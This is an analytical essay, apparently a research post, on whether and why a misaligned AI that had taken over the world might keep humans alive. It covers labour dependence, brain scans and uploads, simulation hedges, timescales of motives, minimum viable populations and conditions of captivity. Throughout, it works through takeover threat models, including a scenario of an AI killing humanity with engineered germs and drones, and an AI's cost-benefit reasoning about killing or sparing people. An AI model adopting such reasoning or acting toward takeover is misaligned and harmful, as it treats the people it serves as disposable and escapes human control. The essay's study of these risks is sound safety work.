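This may be the easiest of Turchin's requests to grant, but it weakens the rest of his case. He argues for sparing people largely because killing them is irreversible, and an AI that believed it could restore them from scans would have less reason not to kill them. Turchin also claims to know a secret that would benefit most misaligned AIs, which he could reveal only if he were alive in a world run by a benevolent AI. He then adds that the only way to learn it is to scan his brain, run the copy and ask it.

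*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) includes a version of reversible killing in one of its two endings. In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in the way of its factories. It infects almost everyone with engineered germs, activates the germs with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". The story gives no other reason for the scans. Five years later, they are in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants, and the AI has apparently revived no one.

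The timing in AI 2027 fits the difference between weak and strong AIs. Consensus-1 kills people about two years after its predecessor becomes superintelligent, when it already has a large robot workforce. Factories in the scenario are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, there would be about 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or about one for every 250 people. The scenario doesn't explain how the robots would reach most of the bodies before the brains decayed.

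Consensus-1 also engineers human-like creatures as a substitute for living people. They sit in offices and approve of everything, because one of the AIs whose goals Consensus-1 inherited has drives that human approval would satisfy. *AI 2027* says the creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

### Selling the record to aliens

Soares concedes that an AI might sell people's stored brain-states to aliens, which would require some aliens to want them. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant asked why aliens would be any more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so a few might want humans even if most don't.

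Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer version in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. In it, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to every star it can reach. It meets aliens whose own superintelligence defends them, and some of them buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. The digitised humans in this alien zoo could then debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died". They call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI takes over, though they don't consider it a happy one.

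Records of people would be easier to sell to aliens than living people, because the AI could copy them for every buyer and would never have to guard or feed anyone. If a list of each brain's connections were enough, every probe could carry records of all of humanity in 80 kilograms or less. The sale might take a very long time, since *AI 2027* assumes there are no aliens within about 50 million light years, but the AI could store the data until then. Trade with aliens therefore gives the AI a good reason to scan people but only a weak one to keep them alive, unless the buyers insist on living people.

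### Where living people are harder to replace

Uploads could be better than living people for research that the takeover would spoil. The AI could start them in a simulated world where the takeover never happened, and repeat the experiment as often as it liked.

Simulating people from brain scans would work less well for questions that take generations to answer. A scan of an adult doesn't show how a child's brain grows, so the AI would need a model of human development before it could simulate even one new generation. It would also have to simulate the diseases, harvests and weather that shape societies, and small errors could build up over simulated centuries. In a real society these processes happen anyway, so the AI could observe their effects without having to understand them.

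If the AI keeps humans for the sake of its reputation, the quality of a scan may not matter. Present methods require a dead brain, which technicians fix with chemicals and cut into very thin slices. If the AI's scanners also destroyed the brain, a revived human would be evidence that the AI had once killed its makers. Living people with an unbroken history would be better evidence that it had not, although the AI could try to fake that too. Simulators can also decide how much to reward the AI for keeping scans instead of living people. Under Matolcsi's scheme, even a perfect scan would earn the AI only a fifth of the reward for sparing people.

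Scans would also make a poor backup for machines, because the AI would need working machines to read them.

The remaining difficulty is knowing whether a scan is complete. Electron microscopes show the brain's structure but very little of its chemistry. Researchers don't know how much information a faithful copy would need about the cells that support neurons, or about the slow chemical signals that influence mood and behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, so a scan could meet that definition and still leave out more than 4 billion neurons.

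Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists. They largely agreed that memories have a physical basis that doesn't depend on continuing brain activity, but agreed little on what that basis is. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static record of a brain.

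An AI could test its scans by watching a person for years, scanning them and checking whether the upload behaved as the person had. The upload might pass every such test and still behave differently from the person in a situation the AI had never tried. That is a serious weakness if the AI wants people as a hedge, because a hedge is meant to cover situations the AI hasn't foreseen. It could therefore keep some living people as well as the scans, but it wouldn't need all 8 billion.

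### Whether an upload counts as survival

An indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to care whether an upload is the same person as the original. Writers disagree about whether it is, and the answer affects what these outcomes would mean for people.

A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute argues that copies of a person can't be that person. If an AI made two copies and each was the same person as the original, the copies would also have to be the same person as each other. They can't be, because one could die while the other went on living. The post compares this to the roughly one in 200 early embryos that split into twins, where it is hard to say that the original embryo survived. Taveira's (2025) thesis, *From Carbon to Silicon*, argues instead that a person could survive uploading. It begins with a dying car-crash victim who must choose between an upload that would control a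 new body and a dangerous transplant of the original brain.

*AI 2027* leaves the question open, saying in a footnote about its brain scans that "arguably" only a few people actually died. Soares, by contrast, defended saying that people will die even if aliens might restore them one day. He pointed out that most people profess to believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

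Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He counts it as a death, for example, if the person objects because they strongly dislike what happens to them after the upload. In the discussion under Soares's post, he also said he would not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and later revived them.

Under this rule, *AI 2027* describes billions of deaths unless the victims, who never agreed to be scanned, would accept the scans on reflection and the AI also runs them, since a scan in storage is not yet an upload. An AI that kept the scans for research might never run most of them, and one that sold them would have no control over what the buyers did with them.

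## How long the motives would last

An AI's first reason to keep people alive is that they keep its machines running. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. With hardware like today's, the AIs would need robots to repair power lines and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also have to survive geomagnetic storms and the pollution from their own industry. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did some of this work, so the need for human labour could outlast the takeover.

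### What still depends on people

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Robots do best at narrow, repetitive jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. But the general manager of a company whose robots handle fabric told Xinhua that humanoid robots can't yet run a whole production flow without people. He expects coordinated work across several tasks to become common only between 2028 and 2030. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that in August people were still faster than the walking robots in factories.

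Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Much of the work in a supply chain also involves unfamiliar situations, because each breakdown is a little different.

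AI companies also need people to build data centres. In *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, Killian (2026) lists a shortage of skilled workers among the problems facing construction. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) found in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* that the projects were pushing up wages in the skilled trades.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of that happening within 20 years, puts his median at 50, and sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He argues that robot hands lack the touch sensors of human ones, and that a robot isn't worth having if its joints wear out and need factory repairs every week. Machines may do 99% of a job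 at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there for the other 1%. Chip factories also depend on unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AIs on that knowledge before then, and that a capable enough AI could recover it by trial and error. Some of Lee's other obstacles, such as thin profit margins and slow regulators, would also matter less after a takeover. The AI wouldn't need to make a profit or get regulatory approval, though it would still have to make the robots.

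Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of which couldn't do much useful work. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main bottleneck is the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. If the AI had to replace 30 million people with one robot each, it would take 10 years at 3 million robots a year, or three years at 10 million. It would take longer if the robots often broke down, and less time if they built other robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière mostly leave out.

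### How the need for labour ends

The need for humans would fade in stages. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, describes three thresholds for any industry. At adequacy, machines can barely keep production going without people. At parity, losing the machines' intelligence would do more damage than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, because they contribute less than it takes to feed and deal with them.

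An AI that had reached adequacy could survive killing everyone, but its industry would slow drastically. It would be better off keeping people working as long as they saved it more time than it spent guarding them, which could be true until close to supremacy. It might also be unsure which stage it had reached. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell how replaceable the last few workers are, and an AI that killed them in the mistaken belief that it could replace them would destroy itself. A cautious AI would run its whole supply chain without people for several years before killing them.

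Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that human help would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment, and that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This seems right about labour in the long run. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result by modelling an economy in which AI can do all the essential work. In that model, human work is worth only as much as the computing power needed to replace it (Fortune, 2026). Restrepo estimates that all human brains together perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, while the economy could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even if the figure for brains is ten million times too low, they would supply only one part in 10²⁹ of the total. People could still work, as horses could in 1924, but their work would no longer cover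 their upkeep.

### Turchin's equation over time

Once labour stops mattering, people need some other use that outweighs the reasons to kill them. In slightly shortened form, Turchin's sum of the benefits and drawbacks of sparing them is

V(t) = S + P + D − R − M

Here *S*, *P* and *D* are the benefits from simulators, practical uses and distant bargains, while *R* and *M* are what the AI would gain by removing the risk people pose and taking their matter. All five can change with time. Turchin requires *V* to be above zero at every moment *t*, because death is final. If *V* were positive for a million years and then negative for a day, the AI would kill everyone on that day, even if *V* would be positive again afterwards.

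Turchin's rule is too strict if each term counts only what the AI gains or loses at that moment. Suppose people will set the AI back by 5 units this year and then bring it 1 unit a year for the next 10 years. An AI that looked only at this year would kill them, even though keeping them alive would bring it a total gain of 5. The rule works if *V* counts everything the AI expects from that moment on.

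He claims that the reasons to kill people weaken as the AI grows. An AI that has colonised half the galaxy has little need for the Earth's atoms and little to fear from its inhabitants. He admits that people also become less useful, but asserts without proof that their usefulness will always outweigh the reasons to kill them.

The first half of this is well supported, although the drop would be sudden. Most of what the AI would lose by keeping people alive comes from delay, and that loss would stop growing once its spacecraft had left for other galaxies. On Greenblatt's estimate, giving people a whole star from then on would take less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources, under a billionth of what it would have lost from a month's delay. The usefulness of people would probably fall more slowly. If the value of what they could teach the AI halved every century, it would take about 3,000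 years to fall a billionfold.

The value of studying people may not always be enough reason to keep them alive. It can keep halving, while the matter and energy they use can't fall below some minimum. The risk people pose to the AI also has a minimum, which may be larger. A one in a billion chance of losing a billionth of its future is an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁸ of that future, a hundred times the value of the star.

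Sparing people also takes more resources again if they are still living on Earth when the AI encloses the Sun. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight and aim its collectors' waste heat away from Earth to avoid cooking it. They add that the AI would need a motive to spare people even if doing so took little effort. Keeping a pile of 41 stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it. If the benefits in Turchin's equation fall to exactly zero, any cost makes *V* negative.

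### The most dangerous stage

Turchin thinks people are in most danger from what he calls a Young AI, which is smarter than humans but not yet superintelligent and is still fighting for dominance. It faces pressure from competitors, people may try to switch it off, and it understands the world less well than it will later. Human bodies are also worth more to it at this stage, because they contain carbon it can easily use as fuel or building material.

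He leaves out how much such an AI would depend on human labour. At first, it couldn't kill everyone without killing itself, though it could kill most people, since a workforce of 30 million is less than half a percent of humanity. The danger of extinction is probably greatest somewhat later, when the AI can run its industry alone but hasn't yet spread far enough to be safe. That period might last only a few years, but all the main reasons to kill people apply during it.

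Turchin hopes the simulation hedge will protect people at this stage. Young AIs are easier to simulate than mature ones, and testing them is more useful to the simulators, so a Young AI has more reason to suspect it is being tested. This protects people only if the AI works through the argument, and Turchin describes a Young AI as lacking understanding.

### How the motives compare

The table gives a rough timescale for each motive. The later rows are much less certain than the first.

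| Motive | What starts it | What ends it | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | The AI's first need for power, chips and repairs | Robots that do the work better than people | Years to decades |
| Study | Questions that people could help to answer | Answers that no longer improve decisions, or good enough scans | Years to thousands of years |
| Origins | The prospect of alien rivals | Enough data about humans, or contact with aliens | One generation to hundreds of millions of years |
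| Hedging | An irreversible choice made under uncertainty | A settled strategy and better backups | Months to centuries, longer if surprises continue |
| Reputation | The prospect of meeting agents who care what happened to people | Proof that no such agents exist, or secure relations with them | Hundreds of millions of years or more |
| Simulation | A large enough chance that the world is a test | Confidence that it isn't | Until the AI expands, or a billion years if it has bound itself |

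Most of these motives can begin at or before the takeover, so when one ends, others can already be in place. But the motives that would last longest are also the most speculative. An AI will certainly need power and chips, but it may never take alien observers or simulators seriously. If it doesn't, it will have none of these reasons to keep people alive once it has learned what it wants from them and is sure of its plans.

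### The odds of lasting

Even a motive that could last for hundreds of millions of years has to survive each of them. Suppose there is a constant chance *r* in every century that the AI stops preserving people. The chance that they are still alive after *n* centuries is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the risk *r* is 1% per century, the chance that humans are still being preserved falls to one half after about 6,900 years. That is longer than recorded history, but much too short for a motive that depends on meeting aliens. For humans to have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, the risk can't be more than about 1.4 in a billion per year.

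| Risk that preservation ends | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 1 million years | 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a century | 6,900 years | 37% | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in a million a year | 690,000 years | 99% | 37% | practically none |
| 1.4 in a billion a year | 500 million years | more than 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

The risk may not stay constant, however, and if it falls, people are far more likely to survive in the long term. Suppose it is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. People then have an 85% chance of lasting 500 million years. At a steady 1% a century, their chance would have more than 21,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Long-term survival therefore depends more on whether the AI becomes more stable over time than on how safe people are in the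 first century.

### What could carry people through

Having several motives would protect people for longer than having one, but not in proportion to the number of motives. If three independent motives each had a 1% chance per century of ending permanently, and any one were enough to protect people, the half-life of that protection would be about 15,700 years, compared with 6,900 for a single motive. With ten motives it would be about 27,000 years. Real motives are also not independent, since a perfect brain scan could end several of them in the same year.

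A short-lived motive can still make a large difference if it covers the period when sparing humans would require the AI to give up the most. If the AI needed human workers until its first spacecraft had left for other galaxies, that period would already be over by the time it stopped needing them. A much weaker motive could then be enough to keep them alive.

A binding commitment could do more, because it could make the risk fall. Matolcsi's scheme involves asking the AI to rewrite its own code so that it will leave people alone for at least a billion years. But an AI that binds itself gives up the option of killing people later if they become a nuisance, and that option is what makes waiting attractive to it. It has a reason to bind itself only if somebody rewards it for the commitment as well as for leaving people alone. The commitment also has to survive every later change to the AI's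 code and pass intact to each of its copies.

Inertia might keep people alive for a while after an AI stopped needing them. Turchin imagines an AI that uses people as factory workers, or their brains as computers, and later has no use for them but finds that killing them would take more effort than their atoms are worth. People could survive this way in a habitat that maintains itself, especially if the AI's attention had moved to other stars, but not on an Earth that the AI had to keep supplying with sunlight, where they would die if it did nothing.

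People might also use the time to become more useful to the AI. Turchin offers to compensate an AI for his atoms with paperclips, or whatever else it wants, and suggests that it could sell people to a benevolent AI. He also proposes that humanity threaten to drop an asteroid as heavy as all human bodies into the Sun, where the AI couldn't easily recover it, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how. A takeover AI would be very unlikely to let people have the rockets. Most plans of this kind have a similar problem, because people would probably need powerful machines to offer a superintelligence something it couldn't make for itself, and the AI would then see more risk in keeping people alive.

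Humans' best chance to bargain is while the AI still needs their labour. Tens of millions of workers could strike or sabotage the chip factories, and might refuse to automate the last factories without some guarantee. But their leverage would shrink well before the AI stopped needing labour. Cotra points out that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

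### What could end it early

Accidents are the easiest threat to deal with. Suppose a habitat has a 1% chance per century of failing and killing everyone inside. With two habitats that fail independently, and enough time to resettle an empty one before the next century, the chance of losing both in the same century is one in 10,000. Humans would then have a 50% chance of surviving for about 690,000 years. With four habitats, that would rise to nearly 7 billion years. Even a weak motive could be enough for an AI to maintain several habitats, provided it didn't forget to.

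Having more habitats would not protect people if the AI changed its plans, because the change could affect every habitat at once. A war with another AI could make a month's delay a disadvantage again, or make the people something a rival might capture. The AI might hand its work to a successor that had never accepted its reasons for sparing anyone. It could learn that no other civilisation is within reach, which would end the reputation motive, or find a way to simulate people so accurately that it had nothing left to learn from living ones. It might also discover new physics that gave it an urgent use for the matter people were living on.

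Reconsidering often whether to keep people alive is not dangerous in itself. If an AI reconsidered every day, and each time had an independent one in a billion chance of deciding to kill people, the half-life would be about 1.9 million years. But an AI that repeats the same calculation with the same information should get the same answer, so most of the risk comes from new information. Discoveries should become rarer as the AI comes to understand the world, which is a reason to expect the risk to fall. But by then the motives of study and hedging can also be expected to have run out, because both depend on the AI having something important left to learn.

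## How many people would live, and in what condition

An AI that keeps people for a purpose has reason to protect only the parts of human life that serve that purpose. In 2012 a reader of *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* imagined that humans had a soul whose only ability was to sense whether certain mathematical statements were true. Machines without this ability might keep people in "truth farms", where they would spend most of their lives judging such statements, until the machines learned to isolate the soul. The reader was joking, but real motives could have the same effect. The AI would keep the farmed people alive and thinking clearly, but would have no reason to leave them families or free time unless those improved their judgement.

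Numbers depend on the purpose too. Suppose that after studying one person, an AI would still lose a share *v* of its future through mistakes about people, and that this loss is inversely proportional to the number it studies. Keeping each person takes a further share *k*, counting both resources and risk. With *n* people, the AI's total loss is

v/n + k × n

which is smallest when n = √(v/k).

Suppose *v* is one billionth. If people posed no risk, *k* would be tiny. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star would use less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. That is about 10⁻³⁰ for each of 8 billion people, so the AI would do best to keep around 30 billion. But if 8 billion people together had a one in a billion chance of destroying the AI's future, and each person contributed equally to that risk, the best number would be only about 90,000. In this example, risk limits the population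 far more than food or space does.

### The smallest population that could last

If the AI wanted as few people as possible but needed them to go on having children, inbreeding would set a lower limit on their number. Geneticists work with the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would become inbred at the same rate. It is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals, partly because some have no offspring and others have many.

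The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains the usual guideline, the 50/500 rule. An effective population size of 50 is meant to prevent harm from inbreeding, and 500 to preserve enough genetic variety for a species to adapt to new conditions. A population is typically five to ten times its effective size, so these thresholds correspond to 250 to 500 people and 2,500 to 5,000 people. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* reports that researchers have since proposed doubling both thresholds.

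Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, applies a standard formula to longer periods. After *G* generations at a constant effective size *N*, inbreeding reaches

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᴳ

The child of first cousins has an inbreeding coefficient (*F*) of about 6%. Keeping *F* below 5% for 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, requires an effective population size of about 390, and keeping it below 1% requires about 1,990. If the actual population is five to ten times the effective size, that means 2,000 to 4,000 people for the 5% limit and 10,000 to 20,000 for the 1% limit. Turyshev treats neither limit as a safety threshold and says no single founding number is right for every settlement.

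Designers of spacecraft for centuries-long journeys face the same problem. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews estimates ranging from under 100 people to 44,000. The anthropologist John Moore arrived at 80 to 150 by modelling hunter-gatherer bands, although members of real bands find partners in other bands, and he expected his travellers to return to Earth. Cameron Smith wanted at least 10,000 people to arrive even after a disaster on the way, so he recommended sending 14,000 to 44,000.

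In *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), Marin and Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a starting crew of 98 could be enough. Their program checks the population every year. It lets women have about three children each until the ship is 90% full, then stops new pregnancies. It can also forbid relatives to have children together. The simulation leaves out mutation and genetic drift, so 98 is a lower limit. The birth rules mattered more than the number of founders. When women had two children on average and could have them only between 35 and 40, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

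Two estimates for space colonies are also low. In *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), a colony that began with 22 people never fell below 10 in 28 simulated years, but the model covers stress and accidents, not genetics. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) cites a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that 110 people could make a colony self-sufficient. Estimates based on animals are much higher. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average minimum viable population of 7,316 adults for 102 vertebrate populations.

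| Estimate | People | Survivors at the upper figure, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mars colony lasting 28 years | 22 | 1 in 364 million |
| Marin and Beluffi, with strict birth control | 98 | 1 in 82 million |
| Salotti's self-sufficient colony | 110 | 1 in 73 million |
| Moore's voyage | 80 to 150 | 1 in 53 million |
| 50/500 rule, long-term figure | 2,500 to 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Average for 102 vertebrate populations | 7,316 adults | 1 in 1.1 million |
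| Smith's voyage | 14,000 to 44,000 | 1 in 180,000 |

Humans may once have come close to these limits. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* describes genetic research suggesting that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were alive between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. But the Taipei Times (2023) quotes a scientist who said population geneticists almost unanimously found the research unconvincing.

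A capable AI could probably manage with fewer people than most of these estimates suggest. Turyshev notes that frozen eggs, sperm or embryos can add genetic variety without including every donor in the population, though somebody still has to carry and raise the children. An AI could store everyone's genome to preserve humanity's genetic variety while letting nearly everyone die. The smaller the living population, the more strictly the AI would have to control who had children and when.

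### The case for a few thousand people

The critic of the 2023 letter claimed that an AI could get every benefit claimed in the letter by keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, such as an O'Neill cylinder (a large rotating space station). The AI would avoid hauling supplies in and out of the Earth's gravity, and it could sedate anyone who caused trouble. If it was curious about dreams and hallucinations, it might need only living brains. The critic thought the AI should sterilise the Earth after extracting everything useful from it, and that the captives' unhappiness would be a drawback for only a few generations.

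The number is plausible if the AI wants people only in case it finds a use for them. It fits the long-term figure from the 50/500 rule, and according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations*, the planners of one station, Kalpana, aimed for 3,000 residents within a radius of 250 metres. But an AI that didn't know what it would later need from people might want more variety. People speak around 7,000 languages, so keeping even 1,000 speakers of each would take about 7 million people.

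A few thousand captives would make a poor backup for the machines. If the AI ran their life support, whatever disabled the AI could kill them too. People could rebuild the machines only if they already produced their own food and air and knew how to run an industry. Rebuilding would also take more people, since a single semiconductor plant typically employs about 2,000.

The critic's proposal would also do little to impress observers. An AI that kept 5,000 people alive would have killed 99.99994% of humanity. Aliens or simulators who cared about the AI's makers would be unlikely to see this as sparing them, and the simulators Matolcsi proposes would reward the AI less if it killed people while taking over.

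The table gives rough requirements for each motive. The numbers depend heavily on how good the AI's substitutes are.

| Motive | People needed | Freedom it allows | Treatment that serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Tens of millions at first, later very few | Enough to do the work | Health, training and rest |
| Study of bodies and brains | Hundreds or thousands | Almost none | Whatever the experiment requires |
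| Study of societies | Thousands to millions | A great deal, apart from dangerous technology | As little interference as possible |
| Learning about alien AIs | The AI's builders, then perhaps thousands of test subjects | Enough for honest answers and natural reactions | Health and a clear memory |
| Hedge against mistakes | A few thousand, or millions for variety | Very little | Survival, fertility and unaltered minds |
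| Backup for machines | Thousands to tens of millions | Control of their own industry | Health, skills and willingness to help |
| Reputation | Possibly everyone | As much as observers can check | Real wellbeing if observers can check it, otherwise the appearance of it |
| Simulation hedge | Whatever the simulators ask for, possibly everyone | A free life on Earth, in Matolcsi's scheme | Whatever the simulators reward |

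The motives that could lead an AI to spare billions of people depend mainly on observers who may not exist. An AI with only the hedging motive might kill almost everyone while still avoiding human extinction.

### How survival could go badly

One participant in the 2012 exchange doubted that people kept for study would live long or well, and suggested that they might be brains in vats, simulations, or inhabitants of a staged world like the one in *The Truman Show*. The AI might even want their lives to be short and hard, because most people in the past lived that way, and an accurate copy of a medieval village would have to include hunger and disease. An AI studying how cultures change over many generations might also prefer people to die young, since it would get its results sooner.

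If the AI needs people to look happy to observers, it can improve their lives or alter their brains. Altering their brains may be easier, which is the worry about nerve-stapled people. The AI would have to maintain better conditions for as long as anyone was watching, but it might need to make a heritable change only once. Such a change could also reduce the risk of rebellion, because people who can't feel dissatisfied have less reason to plan an escape.

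One forum essay describes an AI that keeps a small population of human caretakers in an engineered paradise. A commenter thought controlling their reproduction would be especially likely to cause unrest, as past attempts had. The commenter also asked why the AI wouldn't simulate happy minds instead of keeping people who never changed or thought for themselves. An AI should avoid altering people if it wants them to behave naturally, or if it is keeping them as a hedge and doesn't know which of their traits it will need.

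Because of possibilities like these, one commenter on the 2023 letter worried that asking a future AI to spare people for these reasons "trades off X-risk for S-risk". An X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and an S-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. The commenter doubted that any of the letter's arguments gave an AI a reason to make people's lives worth living, but wasn't confident that the letter would raise or lower either risk.

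If simulated people can suffer, an AI that kept a few thousand unhappy captives at a time could cause far more suffering through simulations than through captivity. About 1.6 billion people were alive in 1900, so an AI that ran 10,000 histories starting in that year would simulate at least 16 trillion people, or 2,000 for everyone alive today. However, an AI could run these histories after killing everyone, so persuading it to keep people alive would not necessarily cause the simulations. It might even reduce their number if living people could answer the same questions. The risk of simulated suffering is a stronger objection to pleas that make an AI more interested in human minds without giving it a reason to treat them well.

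### What could make it go better

If an AI left societies alone to study them, their people could have families, governments and ambitions much like ours, at least until they began to develop AI. But the AI would also have a reason to withhold medicine during an epidemic or food during a famine, because helping could spoil its data. People in these societies could have a great deal of freedom and still suffer much that the AI could easily prevent.

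Observers could give the AI a reason to keep people well. If aliens could interview people privately, examine unaltered brains and watch several generations grow up, letting people flourish might be the easiest way to satisfy them. The same could be true of simulators, who can see everything inside the simulation. This depends on what the observers value, because some might be satisfied by comfort without freedom.

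Comfort would take few resources once people were safely housed. In Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 residents that makes its own replacement equipment uses 19.5 megawatts of electricity. This is 19.5 kilowatts per person, nearly 200 times the power a human body runs on. Eight billion people living at this standard would use about one part in 2.5 trillion of the Sun's output.

An indifferent AI would need only a slight reason to keep people comfortable. Contented people might be easier to guard and less likely than frightened ones to give misleading answers. Sedatives could also keep people quiet, but they would not help if the AI wanted alert workers or natural behaviour.

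Freedom is harder to provide than comfort because free people are more dangerous to the AI. Turyshev warns that an organisation that controls a settlement's air, water, jobs, transport and health records can coerce its residents. A takeover AI would control all of these, so people could live comfortably and still be unable to refuse anything it asked.

### How humans treat useful animals

Laboratory animals show how animals' treatment can depend on what makes them useful. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), researchers in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest in any year under the 1986 law that governs them. About 1.32 million were experiments, and most of the rest maintained established lines of genetically altered animals.

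Researchers rated about 1% of the experiments, or roughly 13,000, as severe. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that 81% of all procedures were mild or below the threshold for suffering. The ratings don't show how many animals survived, and the Home Office doesn't report killings separately, because it counts an animal's experience of dying as part of the procedure's severity. The campaign group Animal Aid says in *Millions of animals harmed in British laboratories* (2026) that most of the animals are eventually killed.

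Horses are an exception, but for a reason that fits the general point. Researchers carried out 12,101 experimental procedures on horses in 2025, but only 100 horses and related animals were used for the first time. The main procedure was taking blood to make laboratory products. A living horse keeps producing blood, so a laboratory has a reason to keep it healthy and use it again. An AI would have a similar reason to keep people healthy if it needed something they kept producing, such as new behaviour.

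Animals that people keep because they are useful may also stay numerous only until something replaces them. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that cattle are still common partly because people can't yet turn the animals' parts into anything more useful, and that cattle numbers might collapse if laboratory-grown meat succeeds.

Captive breeding often involves even fewer animals than geneticists recommend. Swedish Mountain cattle have an effective population of about 130, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, and hardly any livestock breed reaches the newer long-term threshold of 1,000. When the last male northern white rhino died in 2018, only two females were left, and neither could bear a calf. The best remaining hope for the subspecies was to implant frozen embryos in southern white rhinos. People let the northern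 white rhino decline this far even though they cared about it for its own sake.

Laboratory animals are an imperfect guide to how many humans an AI would keep or how it would treat them. Many people care about animals, and their laws restrict what laboratories may do. British researchers, for example, must show that no other species is suitable before they use cats, dogs, horses or primates. An indifferent AI would not share that concern, and nobody would be able to enforce such a law against it. But researchers often use mice as stand-ins for humans, and they have crude instruments and limited budgets. An AI studying humans directly might need far fewer subjects, and could easily give them pain relief if pain didn't matter to the experiment. Humans would also be more useful than mice because they can explain what they are thinking, though more dangerous because they can plan a rebellion.

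### Whether such survival is worth having

Philosophers disagree about what makes extinction bad, and so about how much better it would be if a small captive population survived. Some think extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people who die. On this view, sparing 5,000 out of 8 billion people would be good for those 5,000 if they had decent lives, but would barely change the scale of the disaster. Uploads might change this assessment for anyone who counts them as survivors.

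Views centred on suffering can favour extinction. The progenitors essay concedes that a long future of constrained, joyless survival might be worse than a quick end. This could be true even of a small population. If the AI kept 5,000 people at a time and each lived for 80 years, it would have to replace about 62 of them every year. After 128 million years, 8 billion people, as many as are alive today, would have lived and died in captivity. Their total suffering could outweigh that of the takeover if their lives were miserable, but if their lives were good, their number would be a reason to keep humans alive.

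Someone who cares most about autonomy could regard even comfortable captivity as a catastrophe, because people could no longer decide what became of them. Consent might make a difference. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes a future in which humanity voluntarily gives up control to its own AIs, whereas nobody agrees to a takeover. Even people who accepted captivity for themselves couldn't consent to it for their children. Turyshev argues similarly that adults who volunteer for the dangers of a space settlement do not thereby consent for children or justify compulsory reproduction. An AI that needed a stable population would have a reason to compel reproduction and to stop people from choosing death over captivity.

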